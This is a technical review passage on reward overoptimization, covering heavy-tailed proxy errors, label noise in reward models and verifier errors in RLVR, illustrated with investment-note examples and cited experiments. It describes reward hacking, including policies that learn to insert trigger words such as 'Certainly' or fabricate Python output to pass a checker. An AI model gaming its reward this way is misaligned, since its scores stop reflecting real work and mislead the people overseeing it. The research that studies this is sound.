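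A curve also needs many gold judgments, which are hardest to get when checking is expensive or outcomes take years, the cases that two of the claims are about. At *GDPval*'s $86 per expert review, judging 1,000 outputs at each of ten points on the curve would cost $860,000. If a task takes ten years to resolve, nobody can draw the curve until those ten years have passed. This is one reason researchers mostly study curves on tasks where they can get a gold score cheaply and immediately.

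### Some noise does create a peak

The prediction about label noise assumed that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens without that assumption. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the limit on KL distance lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not so rare, some policies can get arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting model.

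Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the consequences for best-of-n when true quality has an upper and a lower limit:

| Error in the proxy's score | Average quality of the chosen output as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps improving |
| Laplace (somewhat heavier tails) | Levels off above the starting average |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the starting average |
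| Normal, but largest on bad outputs | Can end up below the starting average |

A very high score can come from a good output or a big error. When errors are normally distributed, big ones are so rare that quality still explains a large part of a very high score. When errors are heavy-tailed, a huge error isn't much rarer than a large one, so an extreme score gives almost no information about quality.

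The first three rows all show the regressional effect in its textbook form, a goal plus independent noise. The forum post *when is goodhart catastrophic* assumed independence specifically to study the regressional effect, and bad outcomes were still possible, as its writers explain in a comment. So a peak doesn't prove that an extremal effect occurred. Gao and colleagues had noted that unusual noise could also explain their falling curves, but they thought extremal effects were more likely.

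The last row of the table may be the most relevant to AI judges, which could easily be more erratic on bad answers than on good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed, correct answers win at first when their average score is higher, but wrong answers win in the end if their scores are more spread out. The crossover comes at roughly

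n = exp[ (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ]

Suppose good notes score 1 point higher than bad ones on average, and the standard deviation for good notes is 1. If the standard deviation for bad notes is 1.4, the crossover comes at about 23 drafts, but if it is 1.2, the crossover comes at about 270,000. So two judges that seem nearly the same in ordinary use could have very different curves.

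The peak in this example doesn't require a new kind of output, because all the drafts come from the same unchanged model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the more general point that a proxy can have large errors close to the starting policy, and optimization can concentrate on those errors without moving far from that policy.

### Which shapes are possible, and how far to look

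Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible curve shapes for best-of-n and similar methods: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. They produced the rise and fall with a proxy that was perfect except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a worse response. This error is consistent and involves no random noise, yet its curve has the same general shape as the heavy-tailed one. They also trained small proxies with no label noise and with 25% label noise, and used them to test ways of stopping at the peak.

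Their theorem that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward is too general. Let u be an output's percentile on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and let its true reward be u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰. The average reward under best-of-n is then n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+1000). It rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.52 at n = 3, falls to 0.17 at n = 100, and rises to 0.91 at n = 10,000. Gui and colleagues' more careful result is that the best-of-n curve can't turn more often than true quality does when outputs are ranked by proxy score.

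Their work also shows that a curve with no peak may have ended too early. If the proxy goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of its scores, best-of-n will hardly be affected until n is around 1,000. In one of their simulations with a mildly heavy-tailed error, quality was still rising at n = 512, although according to the theory it must eventually fall back to where it began.

Gui and colleagues then tested 13 real reward models on five kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six were on programming. Programs are easy to check once there are tests for them, but the other four tasks have easy automatic checks too, so checking cost can't explain why programming stood out.

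Another experiment changed only the reward model's input. When a reward model called Tulu was given both the question and the answer, its accuracy showed no clear decline on 500 mathematics problems. When it was given only the answer, its accuracy peaked at the best of 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at the best of 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder while keeping the usual chat format also produced no clear decline, so the change in format may have caused the drop. The problems, candidate answers, reward model, label noise, checking cost and resolution delay were the same throughout.

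### Injecting different errors into a robot's verifier

A direct way to test the predictions is to put different errors into one verifier and compare the curves. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated robot arm. A fixed policy proposes N short sequences of movements, a physics simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one predicted to score best on safety and progress. The researchers either added about 10 centimeters of random noise to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

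They ran 60 task cases ten times each. With a single proposal, the robot finished safely 43.8% of the time and broke a safety rule in 10.3% of episodes. With 75 proposals, the results were:

| Verifier | Finished safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Random position noise | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, every error reduced the benefit of search, but none made the robot perform worse than it did without search. The random noise removed most of the gain without causing an overall decline, as the claim about label noise predicts. But the errors weren't matched in size, so the table can't show that random noise is worse than a consistent error.

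Performance on some individual tasks did get worse with more search. When the arm was too strong, safe completion on the hardest human-safety tasks fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75. With random noise, completion of a soda-can handover task fell from 50% with 5 proposals to 10% with 75, but there were only ten attempts at each setting. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results because the effects were large. When they repeated the comparison for the too-strong arm with more runs, the fall on the human-safety tasks persisted, while a similar fall on obstacle-avoidance tasks was weaker. Predicted reward also fell in both groups, so neither is a clear case of a proxy rising while the goal falls.

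The researchers also counted how often the robot chose an unsafe movement that the verifier had predicted to be safe. Going from 5 proposals to 75 raised this count from 95 to 161 under random noise. It also rose under both arm errors, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. They counted differently for the arm errors, so only the direction of the change is comparable, and it was the same for the random error and the two consistent ones.

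### When the judge writes its verdict in words

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) extended the method to generative reward models, language models that give their verdict as text. The task was creative writing, and the gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. Some proxy judges reasoned before answering, and others gave only a verdict. During training, the policy wrote pairs of stories and learned from the judge's choice between them.

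The verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, even though the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. We would expect the opposite if a judge's overall error rate set the height of the curve. Accuracy didn't reliably predict the result even within a single training run. One reasoning judge produced better policies when it was 79.2% accurate than it did later, at 82.3%. The two kinds of judge had different training methods, so the study doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the lower peaks.

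The timing of the peak also varied with the size of the policy. Under a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, the gold rating of the largest policy (8 billion parameters) peaked around training step 130. The rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and those of two smaller policies peaked near the end of training, around step 460. Gao and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared two policy sizes. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the larger one moved less far in the same number of training steps. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but their curves don't show why the peaks came earlier. The task and the judge were the same for all four policies, so no measure of the task alone could have predicted when each would peak.

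All of these results depend on the gold judge, which was a verdict-only model from the same family as the proxies. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peaks, it preferred the story from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, which is close to chance. In one setting where the verdict-only judge had won, 94% of its policy's stories opened with the same line when the gold rating was at its highest. A weakness that the gold judge shares with the proxy may therefore not show up on the curve.

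## Label noise in learned reward models

According to the claim about label noise, wrong labels should lower the gold reward by the same proportion at every amount of optimization, and should not make it peak. This depends on three conditions, any of which can fail: wrong labels have to cause errors in the reward model's scores, very large errors have to be extremely rare, and the errors can't depend on what a note says or how good it is.

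### How noise in the scores shrinks the gain

Let X be the true quality of an investment note and Z the error in its proxy score, each measured from its average. In the earlier example, where X and Z were independent and normally distributed with equal variances, a note with a proxy score of 4 had an expected quality of 2, because X and Z were interchangeable and so each accounted for half of the score on average.

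If the error has three times the variance of quality, we can split it into three independent parts, each with the same variance as X. The score is now the sum of four interchangeable parts, and the expected quality is 1. The general rule is

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed error and show that it holds approximately for other error that always stays within a narrow band. The formula predicts no peak because the fraction is the same at every score.

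If the company picks from a fixed number of drafts, it loses less than these fractions imply, because a noisier proxy also produces higher top scores. In the earlier example of picking the best of 1,000 notes, the true gain fell by less than a third, from 2.29 to 1.62, when the error variance rose from one to three times the variance of quality. But the winning proxy score rose from 4.58 to 6.48, so the gap between the proxy gain and the true gain more than doubled, from 2.29 to 4.86. A company that watched only the proxy reward would think the noisier reward model was working better.

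### Random mistakes can average out

Label errors don't necessarily cause errors in a reward model's scores. Suppose careful analysts would prefer note A to note B 60% of the time, and a random 25% of their marks are then swapped. A now wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of comparisons. A would stay ahead at any swap rate below 50%, so a reward model with enough comparisons could still learn the right order. But it would need more data, because the swaps halve A's margin over 50%, and detecting a margin half as large takes about four times as many comparisons.

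*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score. If the noise in people's judgments is independent and has the same (reasonably ordinary) distribution for every output, standard training ranks the outputs correctly. This kind of label noise therefore has no regressional effect once there is enough data.

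How much data is enough? The best evidence comes from Aouad and colleagues, who had a 70-billion-parameter gold model judge 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. In the noisy version of the experiment, they drew each label at random, and the better response was more likely to win when the two gold scores were further apart. This changed 33.6% of the labels. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each one. With M comparisons, the results closely followed

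peak gain = a + b √(log M)

For their smallest reward model, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. For a model almost three times as large, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the noise averages out, but that this takes more comparisons.

Their theory shows why it might. Compare every pair in a set of m responses once, and score each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Any one label is unreliable, but a share of m − 1 labels is much less so. As m grows, the expected loss from picking the top scorer instead of the truly best response goes to zero. The upper limit on the gain is the same with and without noise:

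gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the limit on KL distance, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Noise affects only how close the theory guarantees a policy can get to this limit.

The proof's bound on the loss is too loose to be a practical guide, though. Under moderate noise, where a response that is one standard deviation better wins 73% of the time, the bound falls below one standard deviation only when there are around 10³⁵ responses. The experiment is therefore more informative, but it has limits too. Each fit has its own a and b, so a good fit with noisy labels shows that more data kept helping in the same way, but not that the peaks were as high as with clean labels. The noise was also fairly benign, because most of the changed labels would have been on pairs of similar quality, where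 a mistake does little harm.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measured how label noise affects a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better of two responses. Accuracy on a standard test was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half of the training labels were arbitrary, and 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were. With a systematic shift in the labels, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%.

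But accuracy is only a rough guide to how a reward model behaves under optimization. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, each on data with a different fraction of the labels randomly flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. They then measured the gain in gold reward from optimizing each proxy, as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

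Wen and colleagues also derived a formula for how accuracy should relate to overoptimization, assuming that the regression model is true and everything is normally distributed. In practice, reward models with similar accuracy overoptimized to quite different degrees. This suggests that even random label flips don't reliably produce the simple error the formula assumes.

The claim therefore needs at least one more variable, the number of comparisons. Label noise of 10% could do more harm with 1,000 comparisons than 30% with 300,000.

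### When huge errors are not rare enough

The regression formula also fails when errors are heavy-tailed, even if they are independent of quality. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues proved that limiting KL distance gives no guarantee against such errors.

Suppose a note from the starting policy has a 1/t³ chance of a proxy score above t, so that one note in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such a note once in every 1,000 attempts raises its average proxy reward by at least 1, but its KL distance from the starting policy is only about 0.013. A policy that scores above a million once in a million attempts gets the same increase at a distance of about 0.00003. Both policies write almost exactly the same notes as the starting policy, so true quality hardly changes, provided that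 quality itself isn't heavy-tailed. If the chance of a score above t were instead e⁻ᵗ, the same increase would always require a KL distance of about 1.

Kwa and colleagues then checked the tails of the scores from two open reward models. One scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the other, Starling, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, although Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored 2.24, while ordinary responses averaged 0.33. But the chat model was so unlikely to write it that using it for 1% of responses would add 13 units of KL distance and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

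These are the tails of the scores, not of the errors, but heavy-tailed errors would rarely produce light-tailed scores. The experiment didn't vary label noise. Random flips seem unlikely to make the tails heavier and may make them lighter. If 25% of marks are wrong, even an obviously better note wins only 75% of its comparisons with a worse one. A reward model that fits this pair will score the two notes log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 apart. With perfect labels, the better note would win every time, and training could push the scores apart indefinitely.

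Heavy tails could come from the task itself. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a reward equal to a trading agent's profit would be heavy-tailed even without label noise. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tails, but the agent would then have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### Noise that falls unevenly

The open reward models looked light-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues had to explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They mainly suggest that the error depended on quality, but they also allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails.

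They give an example in which uneven noise is enough to cause trouble. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Notes within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other notes get no error. Analysts might produce something like this if they agreed about brilliant and terrible notes but not about ordinary ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and it isn't heavy-tailed. Yet the average quality of the notes the company keeps falls from 0.74 to 0.34 when it raises the minimum score from 1 to 3, because most notes that score above 3 are ordinary ones with a large positive error.

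(Kwa and colleagues state that average quality goes to 0 as the bar rises further. It actually climbs back toward 1, because the highest scores favor the best of the ordinary notes. With independent error, it would rise without limit.)

A single figure for label noise can't capture this, because it doesn't record which notes the errors fall on. Real label noise seems uneven. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

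Recent methods try to estimate the noise separately for each output. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels to do this. Their reward model learns from verdicts on single outputs, "good" or "bad". A second network estimates two chances for each output: μ, that it would be labeled bad if it were good, and ν, that it would be labeled good if it were bad. When the label is "good", the reward model then trains on

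corrected loss = [(1 − ν) × loss(good) − μ × loss(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν)

and there is a matching formula for "bad". If both chances are 20%, the corrected loss for a "good" label is 1.33 × loss(good) − 0.33 × loss(bad). A truly good output gets the right label 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. Averaged over both cases, the loss(bad) terms cancel, and what remains is exactly the loss that a correct label would have given.

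To test the method, Pan and colleagues took three datasets, kept 5% of the training labels as trusted and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied by output. They measured how much of the variation in clean test labels each reward model explained, where a negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Noise correction | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
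|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One noise rate for all outputs | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Separate rates for each output | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Correcting for noise with one overall rate achieved between a quarter and just over half of the full improvement. This shows how much an overall rate can miss, but the researchers made the noise uneven on purpose, so the shortfall with real annotators may differ. Policies trained on the corrected reward models were also safer. On one test of harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter policy's safety score rose from 0.67 to 0.79. But this compares only the finished policies, so it doesn't show whether noise had lowered scores throughout training or caused a fall late in training.

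### Disagreement that more labels don't remove

Pan and colleagues illustrate uneven noise with two acceptable replies, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They say neither quality always matters more. Yet if the true preference is for practical help, their method treats an annotator who prefers reassurance as a source of noise, even though that annotator may not have made a mistake.

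Siththaranjan and colleagues call this kind of problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is. Their example is an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on all users' feedback learns to give this information lower scores, although some students badly need it.

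Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units. The information is worth an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user, but an answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons with one that leaves it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an output wins against the alternatives. This reflects how often people prefer an output but not how much they care. They also proved that no method can always recover the order of average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

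Estimating label noise from disagreement would not reveal this problem. Two random users in this example agree 68% of the time, which the usual formula converts to label noise of 20%. Judges who all want the same thing but make random mistakes 20% of the time would also agree 68% of the time. More labels from those judges would correct the ranking, but more labels from the users in this example would only make the reward model more confident in ranking answers without the grants higher. The reward model gives a lower score to every answer that mentions the grants, so even mild optimization would start to remove those mentions. The resulting loss isn't regressional in the textbook sense, because it doesn't come from random error.

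The effect also appears in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which people had judged half of the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs consisting of a safe response and a harmful one elicited by a "jailbreak" prompt. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, and one trained only on the helpfulness judgments did so in 52.4%. A model trained on both halves, with no indication of which question the judges had answered, did so in 25.1%.

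They also trained reward models that give each output a range of possible scores instead of a single one, then calculated the share of score variation that came from the output itself and not from hidden context. In one version, the share was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 for the combined data. A developer could run this check before training a policy. However, their definition of hidden context includes random mistakes, so a low share doesn't by itself show that people want different things. It would also help to compare individual outputs, because if the range is much wider for some than for others, the noise isn't the even kind that averages out.

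### What happened when researchers added label noise

By 2023, there were signs that label noise does more than lower the curve. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested cheaper simulated judges as a replacement for human ones. The first simulated judge, a single GPT-4 prompt, agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). But its verdicts were too consistent, and experiments with it gave misleading results, especially about overoptimization. A second version used a pool of 13 different simulated judges, flipped 25% of the verdicts at random, and reproduced the overoptimization seen with human feedback. Because this version combined random noise with real differences between judges, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

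Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested random noise alone. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then made one copy of the data with correct labels and another with 25% of them wrong. They trained small reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on each copy and optimized against them by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n with up to 12,500 drafts.

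They used the noisy labels when they repeated the original overoptimization experiments with best-of-n in this setup, because without noise they had found overoptimization difficult to observe at the number of drafts they could generate. So noise lowered the rising curve and also made the fall easier to see within the same range of optimization.

Further evidence comes from their attempts to prevent the fall. They trained five reward models on the same labels, with different random starting points and a different order of examples, and combined the scores in three ways:

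- taking the average;
- taking the lowest of the five;
- taking the average and subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed.

In the main best-of-n experiment, all three ways of combining reward model scores prevented overoptimization when the labels were correct. When the labels were noisy, the plain average led to overoptimization, but the two cautious methods still prevented it. At the largest number of drafts, combining scores improved the gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

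The cautious methods work by avoiding outputs on which the five models disagree, so their success suggests that such outputs caused the damage. The models' disagreement started much higher with noisy labels. It then grew about 2.5 times as reinforcement learning raised their average score, but only by about 20% when the researchers penalized it. The regression formula doesn't account for this shift toward outputs on which the models disagree more, because it assumes that the errors follow the same distribution throughout.

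This is a problem for the hypothesis that label noise predicts a lower curve and resolution delay predicts a falling one. The labels here were available immediately, but adding noise to them still made the fall more visible. Coste and colleagues didn't separate the curves into a slope and a downward bend, so noise may well have lowered the slope too. If noise does both, it would be hard to tell a noisy task from one with slow resolution by their curves.

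Label noise didn't fully determine the outcome either. Even with correct labels, some of the five single reward models overoptimized and others didn't, although all five had learned from the same data. The one that fit held-out comparisons worst didn't overoptimize.

These results don't contradict those of Aouad and colleagues, whose formula describes the height of the peak and not the fall after it. Aouad and colleagues also used each comparison only once in training their reward models, whereas Coste and colleagues went through the data five times, which gives a network more opportunity to memorize wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* attributes reward hacking to this kind of memorization. But the studies also differed in the size of their reward models, the amount of data and the kind of noise, so repetition is only one possible explanation. One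 test would be to train the same reward model on the same noisy labels for one pass and for five, and compare the two curves.

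## Random and systematic errors in automatic checkers

A learned reward model averages over thousands of labels, so some of their errors cancel before they reach the policy. In RLVR, the verifier's verdict on an output is the reward for that output, so its errors reach the policy without being averaged. If the share of wrong verdicts predicts how training fails, the relationship should be easiest to see in RLVR. However, which outputs the verifier misjudges may matter more than the share it misjudges.

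A checker's errors are random if the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. Every wrong output is then equally likely to be accepted, and every correct one is equally likely to be rejected. Errors are systematic if that chance also depends on some other feature of the problem or output, such as its format or a keyword. For example, a judge that passes every note containing a certain phrase makes systematic errors.

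### How random errors set the direction of learning

Two numbers describe a verifier that makes only random errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Youden's J is the difference:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A coin toss has a J of 0 because it accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate. J is negative if the verifier accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

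*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows how J determines what RLVR does. It analyzes one prompt at a time and defines p as the probability that the policy's output is wrong.

1. An output's "advantage" is its gap from the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ.
2. Correct outputs have an average reward of TPR, and wrong ones an average of FPR. Subtracting the same group average from both leaves the gap between them unchanged, so their advantages differ by J/σ.
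3. Training shifts the policy toward the type of output with the higher advantage. The strength of the push is proportional to the gap and to p(1 − p), which is largest when correct and wrong outputs are evenly mixed.
4. A push of a given strength changes p less when p is close to 0 or 1, which brings in a second factor of p(1 − p).

With a learning rate of η, this gives

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

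Every quantity here except J is positive, so the sign of J determines how the policy changes. If J is positive, wrong outputs become rarer. If J is negative, they come to dominate, and if J is zero, the policy drifts without improving.

Suppose half of the company's draft notes are good, and the verifier accepts 90% of good notes and 30% of bad ones. The average reward is 0.6, and its standard deviation σ is 0.49. Good notes have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.6)/0.49 = 0.61 and bad ones −0.61, so training favors good notes despite the verifier's many mistakes.

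According to this theory, random errors change how fast learning proceeds but not where it ends, as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. This estimate is approximate because the errors also change σ.

The theory also creates a difficulty for the claim that label noise forecasts the regressional effect. With random errors,

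average proxy reward = FPR + J × share of correct outputs

If the verifier errs 20% of the time in each direction, J is 0.6. A policy that improves from 20% correct to 90% correct then raises its proxy reward from 0.32 to 0.74. The true gain is 0.70 but the proxy gain is only 0.42, which is the opposite of a regressional effect. The verifier's errors are drawn afresh for each note, so the policy can't learn a feature that reliably earns mistaken passes. The regressional effect appears if the company keeps individual notes because they passed. When 20% of the notes are correct, only half of those that pass this verifier are correct.

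### Flipping the results of unit tests

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python programming problems. They ran each program the model wrote against tests, then randomly changed some of the verdicts. Each run covered 10,239 training problems twice, and they repeated every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

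| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved slightly at J = 0 but failed almost completely at J = −0.1. The results support the theory's claim about direction, but they don't show that noisy training eventually catches up. Every noisy run was still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open where the curves would have ended.

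The two runs with a J of 0.3 also differ, with the 70% false-positive verifier doing worse. Rad and colleagues' formula for speed explains this better than the result they connect it to, which is that learning finishes faster when there are no false negatives. That result would favor the verifier that did worse. When only 13% of programs are correct, σ is 0.19 for the verifier that rejects most correct programs and 0.44 for the one that accepts most wrong ones, so J/σ is more than twice as large for the first. The order reverses once most programs are correct. So even with purely random errors, J doesn't fully determine the speed.

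### When random errors lower the end result

A developer with a fixed training budget experiences a delay as a loss. A second cause is the penalty on KL distance that many training recipes include. Training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back toward the starting policy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that this balance point is always lower with random errors. In their idealized model, leaving out a small stabilizing constant,

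final odds of success = starting odds × exp[ J / (βσ) ]

where β is the strength of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the end. Suppose a policy starts at 20% correct and β is 1. With a perfect verifier it settles at 68%, and with 20% errors in each direction it settles at 45%. More training wouldn't close this gap. But if β is 0.1, both policies end above 99.9%. The proof guarantees some loss without guaranteeing that anyone would notice it.

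In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report that the losses in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. They add that some of this may come from the training setup, which left out clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change the policy.

The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the policy being trained. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues (2025) that reversed the rewards on some questions. With 40% reversed, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar split. Under spurious rewards, its Qwen model kept reasonable mathematics performance and its Llama model didn't improve, but neither model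 improved on difficult logic puzzles. Its explanation is that a model tolerates bad rewards on tasks it can already do well.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on one simple task, working out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They set the difficulty so that their two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with an exact verifier. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems, with four outputs per problem. They then added one error at a time to the verifier and tested the trained models on 500 new problems.

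| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B correct | OLMo3-7B correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
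| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the mildest outcome "delay", in which the policy learns more slowly but ends up performing about as well. Random errors mostly had this effect, although OLMo still performed well below that level after training with a verifier that rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also usually caused only a delay, because the policy could stop doing whatever the verifier rejected. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen got around this by answering in Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector, after which both learned arithmetic.

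The second outcome is a "plateau", where the policy improves but stops improving too soon. When the verifier accepted near misses, by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave. If all four outputs for a problem pass, their rewards equal the group average, so the policy learns nothing from that problem. But near misses require roughly correct arithmetic, so the policy kept what it had learned.

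The third outcome is "collapse". With "Certainly" as the trigger, the policy opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", it wrote Python-like code and made up the output, because it had no way to run the code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

J can't explain this collapse. The verifier with the "python" trigger still accepts every correct answer, so its TPR is always 1 and J is never negative. In that case, the theory of random errors predicts slower learning, or at worst none. The collapse probably happens because a policy's style is set before it reaches an answer. The Python style passes every time, while ordinary reasoning at first passes only about 20% of the time, so training moves the policy away from the style that produces correct answers. Rad and colleagues' model leaves this out because it gives all wrong outputs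 the same chance of passing.

The kind of error doesn't determine the outcome by itself either. The same trigger had no effect on a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training. Accepting near misses made that model collapse at most tolerances, whereas the other two had only plateaued.

Some systematic false positives are also too hard for the policy to exploit. When the verifier accepted any output whose length fell within a certain range, most runs showed only a delay, presumably because the policy couldn't control the length of its outputs well enough.

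### Conditional advantage

To explain why one keyword causes a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They use the exact verifier to compute every output's advantage, then average over the outputs that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average true advantage of outputs containing t

Suppose two of four outputs are correct. Correct outputs then have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in the two correct outputs and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A positive value means outputs with the trigger are better than average.

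The researchers measured this for three-token phrases that appeared in 5–15% of OLMo's outputs before training. They trained a separate policy for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. In each run, the verifier accepted any output containing the phrase. Four of the results were:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
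|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread alongside correct reasoning and led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the rarer ones died out because correct reasoning improved faster than they could spread, while the more common ones took over. The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy trained on it ended up repeating the prompt without giving an answer.

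These results show that a developer who compares verifiers only by their error rates before training can choose the worse one. A verifier that accepts anything containing "reason step by" initially accepts very roughly one wrong answer in eight, but training with it left OLMo with a true reward of 0.02. Training with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random left the same model 87% correct.

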